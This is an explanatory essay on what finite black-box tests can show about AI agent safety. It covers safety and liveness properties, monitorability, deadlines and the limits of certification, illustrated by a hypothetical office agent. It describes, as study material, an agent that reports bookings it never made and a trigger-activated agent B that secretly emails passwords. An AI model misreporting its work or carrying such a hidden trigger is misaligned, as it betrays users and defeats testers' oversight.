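# What finite black-box tests can and cannot show about the safety of an AI system

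## Systems, runs and tests: the ideas needed

Black-box testing of an AI system means choosing inputs, running the system and recording what it does, without looking at its code, internal activity or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers and outside evaluators use it to learn what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold and how it behaves when it acts on its own. One recorded case of X disproves a claim of the form "the system never does X", but no finite number of passed tests can prove the claim unless the tester also assumes something about how the system works. This limit applies to any program with more possible inputs than anyone can try.

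### An office agent and its 1,000 runs

Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a language model that can use software tools) access to its email, its files and the ticket system where staff record technical problems. The agent runs continuously, with no planned end. It must never send a password outside the company, and it must eventually report every fault it finds, such as a failed backup or a dead fire alarm.

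A tester builds a copy of the office with invented staff and passwords, starts the agent in it 1,000 times and stops it each time after eight hours. The logs show that no password left the company in any run, and that the agent found 400 faults and reported 388 of them. The other 12 were still open when the tester stopped the runs.

The tester now knows that the agent kept the password rule in 1,000 eight-hour runs. The logs do not directly show what the agent would do in a ninth hour, or how it would respond to a request worded in a way the tester did not think of. If a message in run 612 had sent a password to an outside supplier, the tester would know a good deal more, because it would then be false that the agent never breaks the rule. Neither the 999 clean runs nor an apology later in run 612 would change that.

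The 12 open faults do not show that the agent broke the rule, because the rule sets no deadline and the agent might have filed all the missing reports in the ninth hour. The 388 reports do not show that it keeps the rule either, because it may never report the next fault. Longer runs have the same problem. If the tester waits eight days, the agent may find a new fault on the afternoon of the eighth, and its report may still be missing when the run ends.

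### Runs, prefixes and properties

The terms for stating this precisely come from research on concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, where each state after the first results from a single action in the state before. If a program halts, they repeat its last state forever, so that every execution is an infinite sequence.

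A *run*, or trace, of the office agent is the full sequence of its inputs, outputs and actions, which may be endless. A *prefix* is the finite part of a run observed so far. The tester's 1,000 logs are all prefixes, because the agent would have continued if the tester had not stopped it.

A *property* is the set of runs that meet some requirement. For Alpern and Schneider, a program has a property if every execution it can produce is in that set. If the office agent has ten billion possible runs and leaks a password in one of them, it lacks the property of never leaking a password, even if that run never happens. There are more possible runs than possible inputs, because a language model usually picks each piece of its output at random from a range of likely ones, so sending the agent the same request twice can produce two different runs.

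The fault rule also has a standard form in their paper, called "leads-to", in which any event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another. Here the first event is finding a fault and the second is reporting it. The paper's example is guaranteed service, where every request eventually gets an answer.

To *refute* a claim is to show by observation that it is false, and a single run that does so is a *witness*. Run 612, in which the password leaked, would be a witness against the first rule. To *certify* a claim is to establish it for every case it covers, including untested ones. This is stricter than everyday certification, which may only require a product to pass a list of checks. Evidence that does neither can still be useful. A thousand runs without a leak can make a leak look improbable, and statistical methods can be used to estimate how improbable under stated assumptions,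 but this doesn't certify that no leak will occur.

### Dijkstra's remark

The best-known statement of the limit is by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never ..." The line is a corollary of an argument about a piece of hardware, though people usually quote it as a quip.

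Dijkstra's university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> such multiplications, about 18 million billion. Each took some tens of microseconds, so testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would therefore perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to come out right because nobody could say in advance which ones they would ask for. Testing a sample of factor pairs was feasible, but it could miss whole classes of critical cases.

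From this Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate that a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box. His solution was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure. The remark therefore applies to testing that ignores how the program works inside, a condition people usually leave out when they quote it.

The office agent is even harder to test exhaustively than the multiplier. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible messages of just four tokens, over 5,000 times the number of factor pairs that the multiplier would have needed 10,000 years to process. The company also cannot know in advance which messages its suppliers will send.

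Dijkstra's working paper *Structured programming* (August 1969) contains the same sentence and ties it to the enormous number of computations that a claim of correctness covers. That October, he said a shorter version at a NATO conference near Rome: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" (*Software Engineering Techniques*, edited by Buxton and Randell, 1970).

Alan Perlis argued that a number of well-studied test cases would cover the whole problem, and that the real task was to find the right ones. Tony Hoare thought exhaustive testing and testing by sampling were both futile, but he saw a use for tests within a proof. They could establish the base cases, and an inductive argument could then extend the result to all other data. Hoare's view seems sounder, because Perlis's test cases are the right ones only if they represent all the others, and a tester needs some knowledge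 of the program's structure to know that they do. Another speaker, Lucas, described an error in how a compiler allocated storage. The compiler's writers and the product tests had missed it, but an attempt at a proof revealed it. When someone asked how often such obscure errors turn up in practice, John Reynolds said they become more likely to appear with time and wider use.

The other half of the remark, that testing does show the presence of bugs, gets too little attention. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), Dijkstra compared a failed test with a counter-example in mathematics. Everyone accepts that one counter-example disproves a conjecture, yet a programmer whose program fails will say that it was only a very special case. The developer of the office agent might say the same about run 612. If the claim was that the agent never leaks a password,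 run 612 disproves it, however special the case. If the developer meant that leaks are very rare, that is a different claim and needs its own evidence. It is a *rate claim*, a claim that failures occur with less than a stated probability under stated conditions of use.

Dijkstra's "never" is too strong if taken literally. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists three exceptions: functions with so few possible inputs that a tester can try them all, the inputs that the tester did try, and inputs in classes whose members provably behave alike, so that one test per class is enough. The third is the most relevant to larger systems, but the tests cannot supply the proof that the members of a class behave alike. The essay also points out that a proof shows only that a program conforms to its specification, which can itself be wrong or incomplete. The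 office agent's first rule, for example, does not specify whether a photograph of a password counts as a password, or whether a contractor is outside the company.

### Two meanings of "safety"

In AI policy, safety means freedom from serious harm, which can take many forms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) draws together the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its policy areas include cyberattacks, biological weapons, child safety, users' mental health and the loss of human control over AI systems.

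*Mitigating AI Risk*, the US Department of Homeland Security's guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, uses a definition of safety from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By this definition, a system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The guidelines add that safety involves reducing the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected ones. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) describes risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be, so safety in this sense comes in degrees.

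In computer science, a *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens, where the bad thing, if it does happen, happens at an identifiable point in the run and nothing afterwards can undo it. A *liveness property* is a requirement that a run can still go on to satisfy, no matter what has happened so far. "Bad" here means only "forbidden", and a violation need not harm anyone. Alpern and Schneider give the example of first-come-first-served, where the bad thing is serving a later request before an earlier one.

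The two meanings overlap without matching, as three possible rules for the office agent show.

| Rule | Does breaking it risk serious harm? | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Never send a password outside the company | Yes | Safety property |
| Eventually report every fault found | Yes | Liveness property |
| Answer staff requests in the order they arrive | Hardly | Safety property |

The second row shows that the technical meaning of "safety" differs from the ordinary one. If the agent discovers that the fire alarm is dead and never tells anyone, people may die, and any policymaker would call that a safety failure, but the rule it broke is not a safety property. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (Computer Things, 2020) also points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. An office agent that froze on finding the dead alarm would leak no passwords from then on, but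 it would not report the alarm either.

NIST's definition makes the two senses easy to confuse because "does not lead to a state" of danger has the form of a safety property, while the accompanying language about probabilities does not. A single log can show that a leak occurred, but not that leaks occur with a probability of one in a million.

### What an evaluation of a current model consists of

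Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names most of the parts of an evaluation. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a *trial*, and the full record of a trial is its *transcript*. A *grader* is the logic that scores the result. The *agent harness* is the software that connects the model to its tools and passes the model's instructions to them. A test of an agent tests the model and the harness together, so the tester's 1,000 runs concern one model in one harness. If the company later gives the agent a new mail tool, the resulting system is untested.

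The model version has to stay fixed for the same reason. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to record the version, the provider serving the model, the exact revision of the test code and all the settings. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. The provider matters because models served under the same name can have materially different capabilities depending on who serves them. The guidance also recommends running each task several times, because outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. One cause is the way providers batch requests together.

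Test results then depend heavily on the grader. For the password rule, a short program could search all outgoing mail for the invented passwords. It would be fast and give the same verdict every time, but it would miss a password that the agent had spelled backwards. A second language model acting as judge might catch that, though its verdicts can vary from one reading to the next, and people have to check a sample of them. For the fault rule, the grader should check that a ticket exists, rather than accept the agent's statement "I have reported the fault". Anthropic distinguishes what an agent says at the end of a transcript from the *outcome*, the state in which it leaves its surroundings. For example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

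Graders also err in the other direction, marking successes as failures, so one recorded failure is enough to refute a claim only if the record is right. In one test that Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4.5 had to deal with a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen. The grader marked it as a failure. When a frontier model fails the same task in all of 100 trials, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken. Somebody should therefore read the transcript of run 612 before announcing that the agent leaks passwords.

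Combining trial results into a single score can hide a counterexample. One leak in 1,000 runs gives a pass rate of 99.9% but refutes the claim that the agent never leaks. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. For an agent that succeeds three times in four, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. Pass@k suits questions about what a model can do at all, while a rule with "never" in it calls for pass^k. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly suggests worst-case figures for risk assessment and averages for typical performance.

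Shared standards for this are recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which opened a draft guide for public comment in January 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The International Network's guidance, which followed in July, deals mainly with automated tests of capability. It excludes several other kinds of test, including attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, so a tester who follows it will have 1,000 well-documented logs but will still have to work out which claims about the agent they support.

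## Why one run can refute a safety property but not a liveness property

When the office agent sends a password to an outside supplier, the log contains a line where the agent broke the password rule. But when the agent says nothing about a dead fire alarm, no line in the log marks a violation, because it could still report the alarm later. Computer scientists described this difference in the 1970s while looking for ways to prove programs correct, and formalized it mathematically in the 1980s.

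### Lamport's two kinds of property

The distinction between safety and liveness properties comes from Leslie Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). The processes in a concurrent program can interleave their steps in too many orders to test them all, so Lamport wanted proofs. He wrote that a proof of correctness has to deal with two essentially different types of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, for example that a producer never puts a message into a full buffer. A liveness property states that something must happen, for example that a program will terminate if its input is correct.

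Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, traces safety and liveness back to Robert Floyd's 1967 work on programs with a single process. Floyd proved separately that a program could not stop with a wrong answer and that it would stop. Most multiprocess programs should never stop, and nor should the office agent, so Lamport needed more general versions of these two properties. He took their names from Petri nets, an older way of modelling concurrent processes, where they have different meanings. The technical term "safety" therefore does not come from the study of accidents or harm.

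Lamport's definitions of 1977 were informal. He made safety rigorous in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness a year later.

### The definitions in symbols

Alpern and Schneider write S for the set of program states, S\* for the set of all finite sequences of states, and S<sup>ω</sup> for the set of all infinite ones. A run σ is a member of S<sup>ω</sup>, and σ<sub>i</sub> is the prefix made up of its first i states. Writing αβ means putting the sequence β after the prefix α. A property P is a safety property if

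∀σ ∈ S<sup>ω</sup>: σ ∉ P ⇒ (∃i ≥ 0: ∀β ∈ S<sup>ω</sup>: σ<sub>i</sub>β ∉ P)

If P is a safety property, every run that violates P has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy P. The order of the quantifiers matters because the same prefix must rule out satisfying P for every continuation.

The password rule meets this definition. If a password leaves the company at step 500, the first 500 steps are the prefix, and every continuation of them contains the leak.

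A property P is a liveness property if

∀α ∈ S\*: ∃β ∈ S<sup>ω</sup>: αβ ∈ P

In words, every finite prefix has at least one continuation that satisfies P. The fault rule meets this definition because, after any log, the agent could still file all the missing reports and never find another fault.

The continuation β can be any sequence of states, including one that this agent would never produce. Suppose the agent crashes at noon with a fault open and nobody ever restarts it. The full run breaks the fault rule, but the log up to noon is also compatible with a restart at one o'clock. Someone who concludes at noon that the run breaks the rule is therefore relying on knowledge about the system, not just on the log.

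Alpern and Schneider also point out that the "good thing" in a liveness property, unlike the "bad thing" in a safety property, need not happen at an identifiable point. It may be spread over the entire run. For example, if an agent is required to keep checking its inbox forever, no single check fulfils the requirement.

They considered stricter definitions of liveness and rejected them. Under one, which they credit to A. P. Sistla, any run that satisfies the property must still satisfy it after any prefix is added to the start. The fault rule fails this test. A run in which the agent finds and reports no faults keeps the rule, but the combined run breaks it if the added prefix is a morning on which the agent found a dead alarm and didn't report it. The definition is too narrow because it also excludes "every request eventually gets an answer", the standard example of liveness. They also argue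 that no definition could be broader than theirs, because if some prefix had no satisfying continuation, that prefix would be a bad thing, and the property would be at least partly a safety property.

### Runs as points in a space

Alpern and Schneider then restate both definitions in topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness and limits. The idea came from the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin. Each complete run is a point, and two runs are close if they agree for a long time before diverging.

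A *basic open set* consists of all the runs that share some finite prefix, for example every run that begins with the tester's log number 37. An *open set* is any union of basic open sets. If a run belongs to an open set, it belongs to one of the basic open sets in that union, so some finite prefix of the run guarantees its membership.

A *closed set* is the complement of an open set. A property P is closed exactly when the runs that violate it form an open set, which means that every violating run has a finite prefix after which P is violated however the run continues. This is the definition of a safety property, so the safety properties are exactly the closed sets.

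A *dense set* has a member in every nonempty open set. Every nonempty open set contains a nonempty basic open set, so it is enough to check the basic ones. P is therefore dense if, for every finite prefix, some run with that prefix is in P. This is the definition of a liveness property, so the liveness properties are exactly the dense sets.

A closed set can also be described as one that contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The set of runs that keep the fault rule is not closed. Suppose the agent finds a dead alarm at step 1 in every run of a sequence, and reports it at step 2 in the first run, step 3 in the second, step 4 in the third, and so on. The sequence converges on a run in which the agent never reports the alarm, because later runs agree with that run for more and more steps. Every run in the sequence keeps the rule, but the limit breaks it. This cannot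 happen with the password rule. If the limit contained a leak at step 500, every run far enough along the sequence would share its first 500 steps and so contain the same leak.

The *closure* of a property P is P together with all such limits. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) defines it as the set of runs whose prefixes can all be continued so as to satisfy P. These are the runs that no finite log could show to be violations, so a tester who searches logs for violations of P can only find violations of its closure. The password rule equals its closure, so every run that violates it has a finite log that shows the violation. The closure of the fault rule is the set of all runs, so no finite log can show a violation of that rule.

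### Splitting a requirement into its two parts

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove this, let P be any property, let C be its closure, and let L be the set of runs that are in P or outside C.

C is a safety property because every run outside C has some prefix with no continuation in P. Any run that starts with that prefix is also outside C, so nothing that happens after the prefix can undo the violation.

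L is a liveness property because every prefix α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, every run that begins with α is outside C and therefore in L.

The runs in both C and L are exactly the runs in P. Every run in P is in both C and L, and a run in C can be in L only if it is in P.

Alpern and Schneider use the same two sets but prove by contradiction that L is dense. If some nonempty open set contained no member of L, removing it from C would leave a smaller closed set that still contains P. This is impossible because C is by construction the smallest closed set containing P.

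To illustrate the theorem, suppose the company tells the agent to move its files to a new server. Under requirement P, the agent must act only with the manager's approval until the move is complete, and it must complete the move. P doesn't restrict what the agent does after that.

A prefix can still lead to success as long as the agent has not acted without approval before completing the move, so the closure C is the rule "no unapproved action before the move is complete". The only runs in C that P excludes are those in which the agent takes approved steps forever and never completes the move. L contains every run except these, so it means "the agent either completes the move or at some point acts without approval".

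That second half is correct but clumsy. Tripakis (2019) splits requirements of this type more naturally in *Formal Specification*, lecture slides for a course at Northeastern University. He uses the same safety property and the plain liveness property "the agent eventually completes the move". His liveness part is stricter than L, but the two differ only on runs in which the agent acts without approval, which C already excludes. So a requirement can have more than one liveness part.

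If the agent deletes a folder without approval at step 40, before completing the move, the log refutes P because the deletion violates P's safety part. If the agent has approval for every step but still hasn't finished after eight hours of work, the log does not refute P.

Many requirements can be split into their safety and liveness parts mechanically. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) does this with Büchi automata. These are simple machines that read an infinite run state by state and accept it if they pass through certain marked positions infinitely often. To get the safety part of a requirement, Alpern and Schneider delete every position from which the automaton can no longer reach a marked one, then mark all the positions that remain. The new automaton rejects a run only when it has no move available, which happens at a definite step. The method works for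 any property that a deterministic Büchi automaton can specify, so someone who has written a requirement in that form can calculate which part of it a log could refute.

A second theorem in the 1985 paper warns against testing requirements one at a time. If a program has more than one possible state, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. This includes the password rule. Consider these two requirements:

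- The agent never leaks a password, or it eventually goes idle forever.
- The agent never leaks a password, or it keeps acting again and again without end.

Each requirement is a liveness property, because after any prefix, even one with a leak, the agent could still go idle for good or keep acting. It cannot do both, so an agent that meets both requirements must never leak a password. One leak therefore refutes the pair, although it refutes neither requirement alone. According to a footnote in the paper, Plotkin was unhappy with the definition of liveness because two liveness properties can combine into a property that is not a liveness property.

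### Liveness properties that a run can confirm

Tests can refute safety properties, in the sense that every violation of a safety property shows up in a finite log. They can verify some liveness properties but not others.

The requirement "the agent eventually completes the move" is a liveness property because any finite log could still be followed by completion, so no such log can refute it. But once the agent completes the move, the log up to that point confirms that the run meets the requirement, whatever happens afterwards. A property is a *co-safety property* if every run that satisfies it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can violate it. Co-safety properties are the complements of safety properties and, in topological terms, the open sets. Bauer notes that a requirement of the form "eventually this happens" is both a liveness and a co-safety property.

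The fault rule also contains the word "eventually", but no finite run can confirm or refute it, as with the tester's 1,000 logs. Bauer says the same of the requirement that every request eventually gets an answer, and remarks that most liveness properties in the literature are of this kind. Completing the move is a single event, but the fault rule applies to every fault, so each new fault creates a new obligation.

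Some safety properties can be confirmed too. "The agent's first action is to ask the manager" is true or false as soon as the agent has acted once, so it is both a safety and a co-safety property. If only finitely many events are possible at each step, a requirement can be both only if it has a fixed horizon, meaning a number of steps within which every run is decided. The prefixes that leave the requirement undecided form a tree. If the tree were infinite, it would have an infinite branch, and no finite prefix of the run along that branch would decide the requirement. But when a property is both safety and co-safety, every run has a finite prefix that decides it. The tree is therefore finite, and a test one step longer than its longest branch always gives a verdict.

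### What an observer can hope to learn

*Runtime verification* checks the events of a running system against a formal requirement. Researchers in this field call a prefix *good* if every continuation satisfies the requirement and *bad* if none does. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart added *ugly* prefixes, which have no good or bad finite extension. An observer can stop watching after an ugly prefix, because further observation cannot produce a verdict.

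Peled and Havelund's *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability* sorts requirements by whether finite prefixes can expose all, some or none of their violations, and whether they can confirm all, some or none of their successes. All nine combinations occur. The table applies them to the office agent. Its fourth column shows whether a verdict stays possible after every prefix, that is, whether the requirement has no ugly prefixes.

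| Requirement | Violations a finite run can show | Successes a finite run can show | Verdict always still possible? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never send a password outside the company | All | None | Yes | Safety |
| Ask the manager before doing anything else | All | All | Yes | Safety and co-safety |
| Begin with a signed waiver, or never email outsiders | All | Some | Yes | Safety |
| Eventually complete the move | None | All | Yes | Liveness and co-safety |
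| Eventually report every fault found | None | None | No | Liveness |
| Complete the move before losing any file, or make backups again and again forever | None | Some | No | Liveness |
| Act only with approval until the move is complete, and complete it | Some | All | Yes | Co-safety |
| Never send a password outside, and eventually report every fault found | Some | None | Yes | None of the three |
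| Ask the manager first, then either back up at once or make backups again and again forever | Some | Some | No | None of the three |

With the sixth requirement, a verdict can be possible at the start of a run and become impossible partway through. At the start, an observer might still see the agent complete the move with every file intact, which would satisfy the requirement. If the agent loses a file halfway through, the requirement can be met only through the clause about endless backups, which no finite log can confirm or refute.

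A requirement is *monitorable* if it allows a verdict in finite time, but Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues report in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that there is no generally accepted definition and that some requirements are monitorable under one definition and not under another. In a frequently cited definition by Pnueli and Zaks, a requirement is monitorable after a given prefix, meaning what the observer has already seen, if some finite extension of that prefix is good or bad. The requirement itself can then be called monitorable if this holds after every prefix, or, on a looser reading, after at least one. The stricter reading is more common, though Aceto and colleagues think Pnueli and Zaks probably intended the looser one. The requirement about backups is monitorable only on the looser reading, and the fault rule is not monitorable on either.

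Even a requirement that is monitorable in the strict sense can be violated without any log ever showing it. The company's two original rules, taken together as one requirement, are monitorable in this sense because a leak is possible after any prefix and would prove a violation. Yet an agent that never leaks anything and never reports a fault breaks the combined requirement, and no log ever shows this. Aceto and colleagues therefore rank requirements by how much an observer can rely on. The weakest useful guarantee is that some run leads to a verdict, a stronger one is that a verdict always remains possible, and a still stronger one is that every violation, or every success, leads to a verdict. Only safety properties guarantee a verdict for every violation, and only co-safety properties guarantee one for every success. This may be why concentrating on safety properties is common practice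 in the field, as Havelund and Peled (2023) describe in *Monitorability for Runtime Verification*.

Bauer also showed that no quick check of a formula's wording can tell in every case whether a requirement is monitorable, unless a widely held conjecture about computational difficulty is false. For requirements written in linear temporal logic, the standard notation, deciding whether they are monitorable is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

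One of two ways to get more out of a finite log is to give provisional verdicts. Aceto and colleagues describe a scheme with four verdicts: yes, no, currently yes and currently no. The 12 faults that were open when the tester stopped the office agent would count as "currently no", and a report in the ninth hour could change that. Every log gets a verdict under this scheme, but any verdict on the fault rule remains open to revision.

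One run can also refute a liveness property if every run is finite and the observer can see where it stops. Every requirement is then decidable, because the observer can inspect the complete run. Many tests of AI agents have this form because they use tasks that finish. In such a test, the observer can determine whether the agent reports every fault before the session closes. The result does not carry over to an agent that runs all year, because the test treats the end of the session as a deadline.

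### Adding a deadline

Suppose the company replaces "eventually report every fault" with "report every fault within 60 seconds of finding it". If a minute passes without a report, nothing the agent does later can make the report on time. The log up to that moment is a bad prefix, so the new rule is a safety property. In logical notation, "within k steps" is shorthand for a finite list of alternatives (now, or at the next step, and so on up to step k), while the list for "eventually" is infinite.

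When a requirement covers a single known fault, a deadline lets a test confirm it as well as refute it. After 60 seconds, the tester knows whether the system obeyed "Report this fault within 60 seconds." A test can refute the same rule for every fault but can't confirm it, since another fault may always turn up.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property only if time keeps advancing. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes that a response within a certain amount of time has many characteristics of safety because time always progresses, and he defines safety and liveness relative to conditions such as that one. Without that condition, a mathematical run could contain infinitely many steps before the sixtieth second, and a sixty-second deadline would never arrive. Something similar can happen in practice if a test environment freezes its simulated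 clock while the agent is working. When time does advance, deadlines can be treated as safety requirements. Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, study a safety fragment of a larger real-time logic, and this fragment can still express time-bounded responses.

Suppose that in the 1,000 logs, 371 of the 388 reports came within a minute and 17 came later, the slowest after 50 minutes. Of the 12 faults that the agent never reported, it found 11 more than a minute before the tester stopped the run and one only 40 seconds before. The 17 late reports and the 11 unreported faults are 28 violations of the 60-second rule. The remaining case is undecided because the run stopped before the minute was up. Any one of the 28 violations would refute the claim that the agent always reports within a minute.

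None of the 28 failures refutes the original rule. An agent that always meets the deadline also keeps the original rule, but an agent that misses the deadline may keep it too, because a report after 61 seconds still counts. The company made its claim testable by adding a deadline, which also made the claim stricter, so some of the failures the tests now find may break only the deadline.

The result also depends heavily on the deadline. All 17 late reports would count as on time if the deadline were one hour, and no eight-hour run could refute the claim if it were ten. If the developer chooses the deadline after seeing the logs, it can be set just above the slowest report, and the logs then agree with the claim because the developer fitted the claim to them. A deadline can also be too short to be useful. An agent that needs five minutes to work out what has failed could satisfy a 60-second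 rule by filing an empty ticket.

This does not make "eventually" the better choice. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, observe that designers who write "eventually" tend to have some bound in mind, and that satisfying a liveness property is often not acceptable unless someone can bound the wait. For example, the company would not accept a nine-year wait for a report on the fire alarm. Designers leave the bound out because they do not know it in advance, it depends on a system that may not exist yet, or it changes when the system does.

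A specification could require only that there be some deadline the agent always meets, without saying what it is. Kupferman and colleagues call this requirement promptness. It applies to all the agent's runs together, because any single run in which a report arrives meets some deadline. Tests cannot refute this requirement either, because a report that takes nine hours shows only that the deadline, if there is one, is at least nine hours.

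For a simple requirement and a system with finitely many states, there is a limit on how long a tester would have to wait. If every run of the system eventually reaches a certain state, every run reaches it within as many steps as the system has states. A run that took longer would visit some state twice before reaching the target, and the system could then repeat that loop forever. This limit is too large to be useful for a language model. An agent that remembered only its last four tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, would have 10<sup>20</sup> states. At one step per second, the limit would be about three trillion years.

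For more complicated requirements there may be no bound, even in a tiny system. Kupferman and colleagues give an example with three states. In an office version of it, the agent may keep the company on its old mail server for any length of time, or forever. If it switches to the new one, mail goes down for a minute and then stays up for good. Every run reaches a time after which mail never fails again. But the agent can always put off the switch for another day, so no deadline for reaching that time holds in all runs.

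The company therefore has to base the number on its needs. For the fire alarm, it can ask how long the building can safely go without one, and for a failed backup, how many days of work it can tolerate losing.

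## Why passing tests does not settle the untested cases

A log can show that the agent broke a rule in one run. The company wants to know whether the agent follows its rules in every run, and the agent can produce many more runs than the tester's 1,000.

A system has a property only if all its runs do. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes an observer who can restart the system at any time, so at any moment the observer has a finite set of finite prefixes of runs, such as the tester's 1,000 logs.

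Tests can confirm some properties for a single run but not for the whole system. For example, a log that shows an agent moving all the files to a new server confirms that the agent completed the move in that run. It does not confirm that the agent always completes the move, because another run may go on forever without finishing. More generally, *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) proves that no finite set of finite logs can verify that all of a system's runs have a given property, unless every system has that property.

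### Four claims and their quantifiers

Let R be the set of runs a system can produce. As before, σ<sub>i</sub> is the first i steps of a run σ. X(σ<sub>i</sub>) means that the act X has happened within those steps, and Y(σ<sub>i</sub>) means the same for Y.

| Claim | In symbols | Can finitely many logs refute it? | Can they establish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system never does X | ∀σ ∈ R ∀i: ¬X(σ<sub>i</sub>) | Yes, one log with X in it | No |
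| The system can do X | ∃σ ∈ R ∃i: X(σ<sub>i</sub>) | No | Yes, one log with X in it |
| The system always eventually does Y | ∀σ ∈ R ∃i: Y(σ<sub>i</sub>) | No | No |
| The system cannot do X | ¬∃σ ∈ R ∃i: X(σ<sub>i</sub>) | Yes, one log with X in it | No |

"Cannot do X" has the same logical form as "never does X", but in practice the two differ in which runs R includes. "The agent never leaks a password" usually refers to ordinary use by the company's staff. "The agent cannot leak a password" is an *inability claim*. It covers every run that someone could bring about through a stated range of *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools, training and effort used to bring out what a model can do. If a skilled attacker extracts a password after a week of trying, the inability claim is false, but the claim about ordinary use may still be true.

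Torabi Dashti and Basin explain the yeses and noes in the table by considering whether a claim about a system stays true when the system gains or loses runs. A log shows that the system has a certain run but never rules out others. A single log containing X can therefore establish "can do X", because adding more runs leaves that claim true. No collection of logs without X can establish "never does X", because the system may have another run that contains X.

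If someone puts a coin in a coffee machine and no coffee comes out, we can conclude that the machine is broken, because we assume it does the same thing every time. But a slot machine that is only required to be able to pay out may still meet that requirement after a thousand losing pulls. A language model that picks its words at random is more like the slot machine, so a thousand failed attempts to make it do X don't prove that it can't.

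This leads Torabi Dashti and Basin to a stronger version of Dijkstra's remark, that even infinitely many tests can show only that behaviours are present, never that they are absent. Dijkstra based his argument on the huge number of possible multiplications, whereas theirs depends on the possibility that the same input gives a different output next time. Trying all 2<sup>54</sup> multiplications once would prove the circuit correct only to someone who already knew that it was deterministic. Tests cannot establish this, because they would have to show that the circuit never gives different outputs for the same input.

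Showing that a system is not deterministic takes two logs with different answers to the same question. Determinism is a requirement on a whole set of runs, which Clarkson and Schneider call a *hyperproperty*. "Can do X" is also a hyperproperty, since it requires only that some run in the set contains X.

Reading the program's code does not remove the difficulty in general. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves this for a gatekeeper who may inspect a program and run it for as long as they like. A procedure can eventually confirm every program that performs a forbidden act, but no procedure can confirm every program that never performs one without also passing some that do. For the rule that every request eventually gets an answer, no procedure can confirm all the programs that break the rule, and none can confirm all the programs that follow it, without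 also confirming some wrongly.

### Two agents with the same record

Suppose that agent A never leaks a password, and that a tester has a finite record of A passing tests. Some message u, such as a long complaint about an invoice, is not in the record. Suppose also that agent B behaves exactly like A, with the same probability for each choice of words, unless it receives u. If B receives u, it emails the password file to the sender.

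If the tester gives B the same tests, B produces the same record with the same probability as A. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help tell them apart, because both agents get the same first test and give the same result, which leads the tester to the same second test, and so on.

Any rule that uses only the test record must therefore give A and B the same verdict. It either certifies both, including the unsafe B, or certifies neither, even though A is safe.

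Several recent papers on AI contain versions of this argument. *Conflux* (2026), which deals with attempts to gain unauthorised permissions through AI agents, states that an evaluator who observes finitely many interactions cannot establish an unbounded property of a defence. A formal model of the defence can decide between the possibilities that the observations leave open, but only by specifying what the defence will do in future, so the verdict is only as reliable as the model.

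The difference between A and B can also lie in time. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers greater than 2, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. The program passed tests of up to a million steps. Whether it will ever perform the act depends on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, which is still unknown.

A small addition to A is enough to produce B. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove a version of the result for circuits of limited size. Their proof uses one circuit that never fails and another that fails on a block of consecutive inputs at a random position. The second circuit needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies between the ends of the block.

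With 40-bit inputs, of which there are about a trillion, the block can contain 274,877 failures. A million queries then have at most a one-in-four chance of hitting it. If they all miss, the tester sees no failures and can only guess which circuit is being tested. The failures make up about one input in four million. Statistical methods can bound a share like that but cannot show that it is zero.

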